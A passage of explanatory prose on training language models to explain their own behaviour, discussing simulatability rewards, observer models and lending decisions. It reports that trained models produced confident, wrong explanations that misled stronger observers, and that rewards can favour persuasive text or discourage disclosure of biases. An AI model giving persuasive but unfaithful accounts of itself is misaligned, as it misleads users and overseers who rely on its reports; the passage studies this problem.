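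Training can also make explanations more persuasive without making them more informative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined language models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Observer models tried to predict what the explaining models would do if the prompt changed. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they improved the weaker observers' predictions but worsened the stronger ones', because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A developer who tested them only on a weak observer would have concluded that the training worked.

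A reward for simulatability therefore depends on who does the predicting. Hase and Potts's training method uses a language model as the predictor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation, and the reward may then go to text that made no difference to the prediction. One safeguard is to reward only the improvement over predictions made without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' score and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) both measure this improvement.

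Cheah and colleagues also criticise an older method, MARIO, which rewards an explanation if it leads a separate model to the correct answer. They argue that this reward favours plausible arguments and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. The problem matters most, as with other unfaithful explanations, when the reader wants to know about the model itself.

Developers could instead reward explanations for improving people's decisions, which is closest to what a bank wants. If the model is right in most of the training cases, though, an explanation can earn a high reward just by persuading people to agree with it, as the hotel reviews suggested. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would remove this advantage, because accepting every answer would then be no better than guessing. But it would also treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally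 bad. A bank can lose more on one bad loan than it would have earned from several good ones, and a refused applicant would weigh the two mistakes differently from the bank.
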